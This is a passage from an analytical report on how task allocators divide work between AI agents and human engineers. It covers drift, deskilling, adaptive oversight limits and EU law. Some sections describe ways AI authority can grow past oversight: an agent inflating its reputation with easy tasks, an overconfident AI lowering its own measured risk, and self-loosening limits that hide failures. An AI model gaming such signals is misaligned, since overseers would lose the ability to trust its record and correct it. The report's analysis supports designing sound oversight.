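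Larger decisions may also get more attention than small ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users may reject a plan because they don't like it, so these rates don't measure errors caught, but they do suggest that people consider a plan more carefully than the latest in a long series of commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An allocator could protect time for those reviews by asking people to approve one plan and one finished change, and leaving the commands in between to an automated check and hard rules.

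## How does an allocator keep up when AI systems and people change?

An allocator's records describe agents and people as they were when they did the work, and both change. Some changes come from outside, such as when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent or customers start to request a new kind of feature. The allocator causes other changes itself. It can tire people by sending them too much work, or send them so little that they lose skill from lack of practice (deskilling). Giving more weight to recent results is a reasonable response to outside changes, but it can make deskilling worse.

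### Forgetting old results

Suppose an agent has succeeded on 900 of 1,000 tickets, and engineers succeed on 80%. An update then lowers the agent's success rate to 60%. If the allocator compares plain averages, the agent's average takes about 500 more tickets to fall below 80%. By then the agent has caused about 100 more failures than engineers would have.

Discounting older results shortens the delay. After each new result, the allocator multiplies the weight of every earlier one by $\gamma$, so a result $k$ tasks old has weight $\gamma^k$. With a discount of 0.97 per task, a result 50 tasks old keeps $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%, of its original weight. Discounting also makes the average noisier. Even if the agent has done thousands of tasks, a discounted average is no steadier than a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ results, which is about 66 results at 0.97.

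| Discount per task | Weight of a result 50 tasks old | Tickets until the agent's average falls below 0.80 | 95% margin of error at a success rate of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 4 | ±18 points |
| 0.97 | 22% | 14 | ±10 points |
| 0.99 | 61% | 41 | ±6 points |
| None (1,000 past results) | 100% | 500 | ±2 points |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the allocator reacts almost at once, but often to chance variation. If it discounts both the agent's and the engineers' records, it will by chance rank an agent with a true success rate of 0.90 below engineers at 0.80 about a fifth of the time.

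A sliding window keeps the most recent results at full weight and drops the rest. A window of 66 results is as noisy as a discount of 0.97. It takes about 22 tickets to react to the update instead of 14, but after 66 tickets it contains no results from the old version, while discounting still gives them 13% of the weight.

Forgetting also keeps the allocator exploring. When a mode goes unused, its discounted number of tries shrinks and its UCB bonus grows until the allocator tries it again. These tries let the allocator detect when a once-poor agent has improved, but they can also send many tasks to a worse mode. With two modes, a discount of 0.97 and an exploration constant of 1, a mode that is worse by 0.10 gets about 39% of the tasks indefinitely.

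The effect of a discount factor also depends on how often it is applied. Pelechano and colleagues built discounted UCB into HAAS with a factor of 0.97 but left it out of their experiments, because it behaves almost exactly like UCB1 over eight cycles. That is true if the discount applies once per cycle, since the oldest results still keep 81% of their weight. If it applied after each of the roughly 150 subtasks in a software run, the oldest results would keep only about 1%.

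### Experts who come and go

Duy and colleagues' online deferral method scores every possible answer and every available expert using a weighted sum of the task's features, and normally picks the option with the highest score. It leaves out experts who are off shift.

The method gets only bandit feedback, so on task $t$ it explores by picking at random among the available options with probability $\min(1/2,\ t^{-1/3})$, which is 10% at task 1,000 and about 2% at task 100,000. It corrects for its uneven choices with inverse-probability weighting. A shrinking exploration rate suits a stable world better than a changing one. By task 100,000, with seven options, each is tried at random only about once in 325 tasks, so a good expert who joins late may wait a long time for a chance.

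The proof that regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ requires, among other things, that one linear rule minimises the method's training loss on every task at once. The faster $\sqrt{T}$ rate requires a much stricter condition, that one option holds almost all of the total score (at least 99% over 10,000 tasks). The scores of the possible answers are their probabilities, which add up to 1, and the experts' scores are added to that. The condition can therefore hold only if the answer is nearly certain and every available expert is nearly worthless, so there is no reason to defer to anyone. Duy and colleagues describe it as a theoretical low-noise case and don't assume it in their experiments.

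Low regret also doesn't guarantee that an allocator is keeping up, because regret is measured against the best *fixed* rule. Suppose one engineer is right 90% of the time in the first half of the year and 50% in the second, and a colleague is the reverse. If no feature indicates the date, a fixed choice between them is right 70% of the time, so an allocator that is also right 70% of the time has no regret. An allocator that switched engineers at midyear would be right 90% of the time.

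The proof also assumes that each expert's accuracy and availability can change over time, but not in response to the allocator's decisions. For example, it covers an engineer who gets worse in July, but not if the decline happened because the allocator sent them no tickets in June.

In the hardest published test, the method sorted 100,000 Reuters news articles into four categories using three simulated experts. Each expert was perfect on two categories and guessed on the others. Over time, their strengths moved to different categories and their availability changed. The experts the method consulted remained highly accurate, and overall accuracy rose during the shift. The method also beat a confidence-based rule on images with real human labels. These results are encouraging, but the Reuters tests used a different update rule from the one in the proofs, and experts who are either perfect or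 guessing are easier to tell apart than real engineers.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

An allocator that notices a decline quickly still needs people to take over the work. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI whose reliability switches between a stable state and a drift state, backed by a limited number of reviewers. Each task arrives with a risk score $s$ from 0 to 1. The best policy sends it to a person if

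$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \ge c_h + \Delta V(q,\theta),$$

where $c_{\text{auto}}$ is the expected loss if the AI decides in state $\theta$, $c_h$ is the cost of a review, and $\Delta V$ is the future cost of adding one more task to a queue of length $q$. This last term is a shadow price, like the one that enforces quotas, but it moves with the queue.

In the simulation, the expected loss at risk score $s$ is $50s^2$ in the stable state and $100s^2$ during drift, when the AI is less reliable. Each review adds a loss of 2. If lengthening the review queue by one task adds no further loss, the system sends the AI's work to review from a risk score of 0.20 in the stable state and 0.14 during drift. When reviewers are busy and lengthening the queue adds a loss of 6, those cutoffs rise to 0.40 and 0.28, so the system reviews less of the AI's work.

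Drift can also raise the cutoff, because a longer queue ahead makes reviewers' time more valuable. In the example, if drift raised the queue cost from 6 to 14, the cutoff would stay at 0.40. Wang and Rachev exclude this by assuming that drift adds more to the expected loss than to the queue cost at every risk score. In their simulation, however, drift adds nothing to the loss at a score of zero, so the assumption would fail if drift raised the queue cost at all. The cutoff fell during drift in the simulation, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that fall.

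| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Responding to drift as well as the queue lowered the cost by only 3.5% but cut severe errors by almost half. The 55% reduction in cost relative to a fixed cutoff is not credible, because the fixed policy left the reviewers nearly idle. The five reviewers could handle six tasks a minute at 1.2 each, although the paper gives 7.5. With the published settings, a fixed cutoff of 0.30 would have a cost of about 23 a minute, lower than that of the supposedly optimal policy. This assumes that the table gives costs per minute, which seems likely because the cost of leaving everything to the AI would be about 64.

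Wang and Rachev also prove that if safety requires more reviews on average than people can do, either the queue grows without limit or unsafe decisions go through. But even when people have enough capacity on average, a large backlog can build up during drift. Suppose reviewers can handle six tasks a minute, and safety requires three reviews a minute in the stable state and nine during drift, which takes up a fifth of the time. The average is only 4.2, but the backlog grows by three tasks a minute during drift. Drift lasts five minutes on average in the simulation, which adds 15 tasks, but Wang and Rachev say that repairing a real model takes hours to weeks. Eight hours of drift would add 1,440 tasks, and reviewers would need another eight hours to clear them.

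The model also assumes that reviewers are perfect and their ability never changes, so people can always step in when the AI fails. Deskilling undermines this assumption.

### The deskilling loop

Fatigue and deskilling both make a person perform worse. An allocator usually responds by sending that person less work, which helps if they are tired but makes deskilling worse.

Fatigue is the simpler case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as their workload accumulates. Only tasks sent to the person add fatigue, so the deferral rule determines how accurate the person will be. An allocator that ignores this can wear out its best people. *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (2026) simulates allocators that rank contractors by reputation or by several fixed criteria.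 In 36% to 38% of episodes, these allocators chose contractors who were already protecting themselves from overload, which caused 23 to 29 burnouts over 200 episodes.

Deskilling feeds on itself.

1. The AI does slightly better than engineers on some type of ticket, so the allocator sends it more of them.
2. The engineers get less practice.
3. Their success rate falls on the tickets they still get.
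4. The allocator's estimates now favour the AI by more, so it sends the engineers even fewer tickets.

Discounting speeds this up because each decline shows in the estimates sooner. The engineers' recorded success rate may also fall without any loss of skill if the AI has taken the easy tickets and the allocator has no feature that identifies the hard ones.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn the loop into two equations. A person has skill $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and delegates a share $p$ of tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$:

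$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\bigl[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\bigr],$$
$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\bigl[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\bigr].$$

In the first equation, work done without AI builds skill and delegated work erodes it at a rate set by $\Delta$. In the second, delegation rises at a speed set by $\kappa$ whenever the AI's expected loss is lower than the person's. In this model the person decides how much to delegate, but a learning allocator that moves work towards the better performer would have much the same effect.

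In the only two stable outcomes, the person either has full skill and delegates nothing or has no skill and delegates everything. Small differences at the start determine which outcome they reach. With the paper's default settings ($\theta_a = 0.5$, $\kappa = 3$, $\Delta = 2$), a person with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks eventually overtakes the AI and stops delegating. If the same person starts at 30%, they end up delegating everything. A better AI makes this outcome more likely. At an AI skill of 0.7, the person who starts at 20% also loses their skill, and delegation can seem to improve results for much longer.

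Nobody has fitted these equations to data, and real skill is unlikely to fall to zero. Huang and Vishnoi found two competing outcomes in several variants, including one in which people learn from the AI's work. But according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which describes a similar loop, no study has followed people over time to test the whole loop.

### Why regret misses the loss

In a standard bandit, an arm's average reward doesn't depend on how often the allocator has chosen it. Other bandit models allow arms to change with use, as when a machine wears out or a tired worker recovers while idle. Human skill also changes with use, since it improves with practice and fades without it.

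Suppose the AI succeeds on 85% of tickets. An engineer starts at 80%, gains one percentage point for each month of full-time practice up to 95%, and loses one point for each month without any. Over three years, an allocator that always uses the AI has no regret by the usual measure, because each month the AI is better than the engineer at their current skill level. Sending every ticket to the engineer would have been slightly less successful than using the AI for the first five months, but would have averaged almost 92% over the three years.

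As with fatigue in HAAS, the reference includes the neglected person, so the loss shows up only when whole policies are compared, as Heydari proposes. Even that comparison leaves out the value of keeping people in practice if the AI always outperforms them, because their skills don't raise average reward until an outage or a bad update means the company needs them.

### What happened to endoscopists

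The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured skill after exposure to medical AI, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

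The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

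| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their results were about the same as before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69. The order of the phases was fixed, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

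Together, the two studies do not settle whether a few months with this kind of AI harms doctors' skill. They also test a mild form of the problem, because the doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves. An engineer whose tickets all go to autonomous mode gets no practice, which seems more likely to harm skill.

HAAS cannot settle the question either, because its simulated skill loss is too slow to matter over eight cycles.

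### Keeping people in practice

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of three harms to skill to remedy, at least in principle, because the lost practice can be restored. It also describes it as the most visible, because assessment results get worse. But assessments show the decline only if people take them without the AI. To reliably detect a six-point fall like the Polish one in a single engineer, a company would need about 820 unaided tickets before and 820 after, so it is better to guarantee practice in advance than to wait for proof of a decline.

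A minimum human share does this and, like the quotas of Wu and colleagues, also keeps the human estimate current. How large the share should be is unclear. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if people do a fixed share $h$ of the work, their skill settles at

$$\frac{h}{h + \Delta(1-h)}.$$

With a 10% share, that is 0.05 if skill decays at the default rate of 2, but 0.53 if it decays at a rate of 0.1. Nobody has measured the rate of skill decay for software engineers.

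Which tickets people get also matters, because a quota that maximises reward gives them the ones where the AI's lead is smallest, and those may exercise only a few skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may end up handling only complex exceptions and critical failures, while junior staff lose the simple tasks they learn from. It proposes adding skill development to the allocator's objectives. A company could also draw some practice tickets at random from each type. Engineers could solve a few tickets that the agent has already completed, without seeing its answers. This would give them practice and let the company compare their work directly with the agent's, without delaying customers.

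Another approach is to penalize the AI for each task it takes. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty $\lambda$ to the AI's loss has the same effect on delegation as making the AI less skilled. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.16 makes an AI with a skill of 0.7 compete as if its skill were 0.5, which is enough to save the person who starts at 20%. The penalty has to rise as the AI improves, whereas a minimum share holds however skilled the AI becomes.

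### Responding to model updates and unannounced changes

When a company knows that a model has changed, the allocator can treat the new version as a new agent and carry over only a little of the old evidence. The company shouldn't wait for discounting to reduce the weight of the old results. If the allocator keeps the equivalent of 20 results at the old 90% success rate, its estimate for a version that succeeds 60% of the time falls below the engineers' 80% after about 10 tickets instead of 500. The first tickets should go through supervised mode, so that a reviewer sees the failures before customers do. The same applies when the agent's instructions or tools change. An improved version also needs a fresh start, or old failures will count against it.

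Change detection can catch updates that nobody announces. For example, the company could check each block of 30 tickets from an agent that normally fails on 10% and raise an alarm at eight or more failures. If the agent stayed stable, fewer than one block in 100 would trigger a false alarm. If the failure rate jumped to 40%, the next full block would trigger the alarm 96% of the time. If it rose only to 20%, each block would have a 24% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection would take about 125 tickets on average. The alarm also depends on somebody noticing the failures. Wang and Rachev mention statistical tests on the incoming tasks, which can detect a change sooner because they don't need results. However, these tests can't show whether a change in the work has made the agent perform worse.

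An alarm about an agent is a reason to give it less unsupervised work. When the alarm is about a person, the allocator should check their recent workload before changing their share, because results alone don't show whether they need rest or practice. If the decline follows weeks of heavy reviewing, they probably need fewer tasks. If it follows weeks with hardly any tickets of that type, they need more, with a colleague checking the work until their results recover.

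## Should the oversight limits themselves change with experience?

An oversight limit written for last year's agent may be too strict for this year's, or too lenient after a bad update. People can set fixed limits and revise them only when they see a reason to. A published formula can also loosen the limits as experience builds up, or a program can optimise them, much as a bandit algorithm optimises the choice of mode.

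### What a fixed limit costs

The main argument for letting limits change is that a fixed limit wastes more human time as the AI improves. Suppose a rule requires supervised mode for 2,000 refactoring tickets a year, where refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does. At 15 minutes per ticket, review takes 500 hours a year, and reviewers catch 60% of the bad changes. If the agent gets 10% of changes wrong, reviewers stop 120 bad changes a year, or one for about every four hours of review. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, they stop 12, or one for about every 42 hours.

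At €50 an hour, stopping one bad change then costs about €2,100, which is worth paying to prevent a €20,000 mistake but not a €50 one. Improvement therefore justifies relaxing the limits where mistakes are cheap long before relaxing them where mistakes are expensive.

The advantage of a fixed limit is that a misleading record of results can't move it.

### A formula that counts experience

HAAS uses a formula to loosen its general cap as experience grows. In the autonomy budget that Pelechano and colleagues use, experience has a weight of 0.45, low risk 0.30 and process maturity 0.25, and each factor is scored from 0 to 1. The table shows how much experience is needed to allow autonomous mode when maturity and risk are both 0.5 and no task-specific rule applies.

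| Rule level | Budget threshold | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| L2 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| L3 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| L4 | 0.78 | 1.12, which is impossible |

At L4, the separate risk limit of 0.40 would keep this task out of autonomous mode anyway. At L2, more experience gradually allows riskier work. A task with a risk of 0.1 needs an experience of 0.41, and one with a risk of 0.6 needs 0.74. Because the terms are added together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. For example, raising process maturity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the experience needed at L2 from 0.68 to 0.40.

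Pelechano and colleagues never define experience or process maturity. Experience could mean the number of completed tasks, the time since launch or the seniority of the person. If it were a count of tasks, scaled to reach 1 at 100 tasks, the L2 cap would loosen after 68 tasks, even if the agent had failed all of them. No term in the formula measures how well past tasks went, and failures don't raise the risk score. Unless the software defines experience in a way the paper leaves out, the cap can loosen after many tasks that went badly.

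The experiments don't show how the cap behaves as experience grows, since the supervised share at L2 hardly changed in the longer runs.

If the agent's success rate replaced experience, an agent that succeeded on 68% of its tasks would qualify at L2, which is far too lenient for most unsupervised work. A clearer limit would be a maximum failure rate for each type of task, measured afresh on audited work for each new version of the agent. Publishing a formula is still a sound idea, because engineers and auditors can work out in advance what it will allow.

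### Optimising the AI's authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as something to optimise at every decision. The application is investment. An AI recommends one portfolio, $u_{\text{AI}}$, and an older, validated process recommends another, $u_{\text{ref}}$. The policy chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the organisation holds the mixture

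$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

The best weight depends on a hidden state, which in the experiments is the condition of the market. In a simple version, the market is either calm or in crisis. Nobody can observe directly which it is, so the policy keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each condition.

1. The policy carries its last belief forward, using set probabilities that calm gives way to crisis and the reverse.
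2. The AI supplies its own probabilities for the two conditions, and the policy combines them with the belief by Bayes' rule.
3. The policy computes a measure called Belief-at-Risk, $\text{BaR} = H(1+D)\,C$. Here $H$ is the uncertainty of the belief on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ measures how sharply the belief has just shifted, and $C$ is the expected loss under the belief.
4. The policy picks $\alpha$ from a short list to maximise the total over time of

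$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda_1\,\text{risk} - \lambda_2\,\alpha\,\text{BaR} - \lambda_3\,\lVert u - u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lambda_4\,\text{cost of intervening},$$

with later rounds counting for less.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting when the state is hidden. People limit the AI indirectly, by setting the weights $\lambda$ on the penalties. When Dixon replayed the policy on historical market data, raising the weight on Belief-at-Risk from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the AI's average share from 0.75 to 0.54.

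Dixon proves that an optimal policy exists, that the current belief can replace the full history of evidence about the hidden state, and that the mixture always stays within the permitted portfolios. Three other results follow almost directly from their assumptions. The AI's authority never rises with Belief-at-Risk, provided that effects on later rounds don't cancel the penalty. Better evidence increases the AI's authority if it makes delegation more valuable. The AI's reported confidence score has no effect if it changes nothing else in the calculation.

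That last result offers less protection than it seems to, because an overconfident AI can also supply overconfident probabilities in step 2. Suppose the last belief was 90% calm, each condition has a 10% chance of changing, and the losses are 0 in a calm market and 1 in a crisis. If the AI puts the probability of calm at 60%, Belief-at-Risk is 0.07. If the AI puts it at 99%, Belief-at-Risk drops to 0.00005. An AI that is wrongly sure of calm therefore lowers the measured risk of trusting it. Dixon also tracks the AI's reliability from past results, which can reveal this overconfidence, but only after the results are known.

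The formula's second weakness is that multiplying by uncertainty makes a near-certain crisis look safe. A settled belief that a crisis is 50% likely scores 0.50, while a settled belief that it is 99% likely scores only 0.08.

### What the optimised policy gained

Dixon simulated 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI. The table shows average annual growth. The last column is a rough estimate of what a fixed one-third share for the AI would have earned, calculated as a weighted average of the reference process and AI columns.

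| Kind of AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy | Fixed one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The adaptive policy clearly beat a fixed share only with the fragile AI, whose reliability broke down. In the other three cases, a fixed share would have done about as well. With the fragile AI, the policy also kept the average worst fall from a peak to 12.5%, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. The benefit of adapting seems to come mainly from withdrawing authority when an AI gets worse, and much less from granting more when it gets better, since the policy captured only a third of the extra growth possible with the perfect AI.

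In a separate comparison, Dixon tested the policy against five simpler ones, including a fixed threshold on the AI's confidence. Dixon's policy came first in three of four settings on a score called governance utility, followed each time by a set of rules modelled on US guidance for banks' models. Dixon's policy scored 0.048 with fragile AI and 0.056 with improving AI, compared with 0.039 and 0.008 for those rules. In the fourth setting, where the AI was persistently poor, a rule that shrinks towards the reference process did slightly better. Dixon's policy had an average rank of 1.25 on this score, compared with 4.25 for the confidence threshold.

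However, Dixon's policy was designed to maximise governance utility, so it had an advantage over the others on that measure. On the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, Dixon's policy and the confidence threshold both had an average rank of 3. The simulations therefore show that the optimised policy balances returns against the chosen penalties better than a fixed threshold does, but not that it invests better.

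The policy also needs better evidence than most task allocators have. Market prices become public whoever made the decision, so an investor can score both recommendations afterwards. For each ticket, a task allocator sees only the result of the mode it chose. Even in the simulations, the condition with the highest probability was the true one only 54.6% of the time on average.

The mixture also doesn't carry over to tickets, because a company can't publish a third of a code change the way an investor can put a third of a portfolio under the AI's control. If $\alpha$ were instead the AI's share of tickets, the AI would have full control of each ticket in that share.

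### When the limit learns from the same results

An oversight limit is meant to hold even when the allocator's estimates are wrong. If the limit depends on the same results as those estimates, both can fail together.

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, and a rule opens autonomous mode once the recorded failure rate drops below 5%. Reviewers catch 60% of the bad changes at first, so the recorded rate is 6% and the mode stays closed. As they tire, they catch only 40%, the recorded rate falls to 4%, and autonomous mode opens. From then on, the company depends on customers, who report 30% of the failures, so the recorded rate drops to 3%. Loosening the limit has therefore left more of the agent's failures unrecorded, which makes the looser limit look justified. A fixed limit would have kept an engineer checking every change, though it would not have corrected the allocator's estimate.

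Dixon's market replay contains a warning of this kind, because the policy gave the AI more authority as the results got worse. As Dixon gradually restored the AI's evidence and recommendations from a deliberately degraded version to the original, the AI's share rose from 0.26 to 0.76 and the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. One stretch of market history can't establish the cause, and Dixon acknowledges that the test varied the quality of the evidence artificially and did not measure forecasting skill.

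Success on easy tasks can also loosen an agent's limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, proposes graduated authority, in which agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. The paper warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to, because an allocator tends to give new agents the easy tickets. The paper proposes replacing the single reputation score with separate credentials for each kind of work, issued by others who can vouch for it, so success on easy tickets would not earn authority over risky ones.

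### Having a person approve each change

As a middle course, the system could propose a change to a limit, and an accountable person could approve or refuse it using evidence that the allocator didn't select. *Intelligent AI Delegation* supports much of this, though it is a design proposal, not an experiment. For high-stakes work, it recommends granting permissions only for the duration of a task and, where appropriate, only after a person or an outside party approves. It also argues that whoever delegates a task must settle both who is responsible for it and who has authority over it, because otherwise responsibility spreads along a chain of agents until nobody can tell who is to blame.

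Suppose the allocator proposes autonomous mode for the refactoring tickets, and the company will accept a failure rate of up to 2%. By the $3/n$ rule, 150 random audits without a failure would be independent evidence supporting the switch, if the auditors notice every failure. Engineers can audit the agent's drafts while the tickets are still in supervised mode, so no unread code goes live for the test. Even at an hour each, the audits would take 150 hours once, while the switch would save 500 hours of review every year.

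An agent that fails 4% of the time would have only a 0.2% chance of passing the test, but one that fails 0.5% of the time would still have only a 47% chance. Many good agents would therefore have to wait for a larger sample. That delay seems acceptable for limits on moderately serious mistakes.

Repeated proposals weaken the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the system proposes the change every month, with 150 new audits each time, the agent has a 45% chance of passing at least once in a year. The approver should therefore see every audit of the current version, including those from earlier proposals, and the company should limit how often the system can propose the change.

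Because random audits are likely to miss rare disasters, a clean set of them should never open a limit on that kind of harm.

The approver could still start approving changes without scrutiny. A few large decisions a year may get more attention than dozens of small prompts a day, as Anthropic's coding agent suggests, where plans are rejected more often than single commands. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, in which a large gap in experience or rank stops junior people from voicing concerns. A manager may likewise hesitate to question a system that has far more data. Approval also provides little protection if the approver's budget gains from the saved hours while another team deals with the failures.

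Tightening a limit doesn't need the same procedure. The framework recommends automatically revoking an agent's permissions, along the whole chain of delegation, if its reputation suddenly drops or monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. This difference makes sense because a false alarm mostly wastes human time, while missing a real problem can allow serious harm. It also fits Dixon's simulations, where the gain came from pulling back. A sudden tightening can overwhelm reviewers, though, so less urgent work should wait until they have time for it.

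### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it allows oversight limits to change. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and that the oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

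Article 14 sets no minimum share of tasks for human review, so a company could relax its limits as the evidence improves. But it could not let a formula or an optimiser relax them so far that nobody could intervene.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed that date, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

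A coding agent that fixes ordinary tickets is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the allocator that assigns the tickets might be. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields the high-risk rules will cover from December 2027. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. An allocator that tracks each engineer's error rate or fatigue could fall under Annex III. The company would then need people who can understand and overrule the allocator, including any proposal it makes to loosen its own limits.
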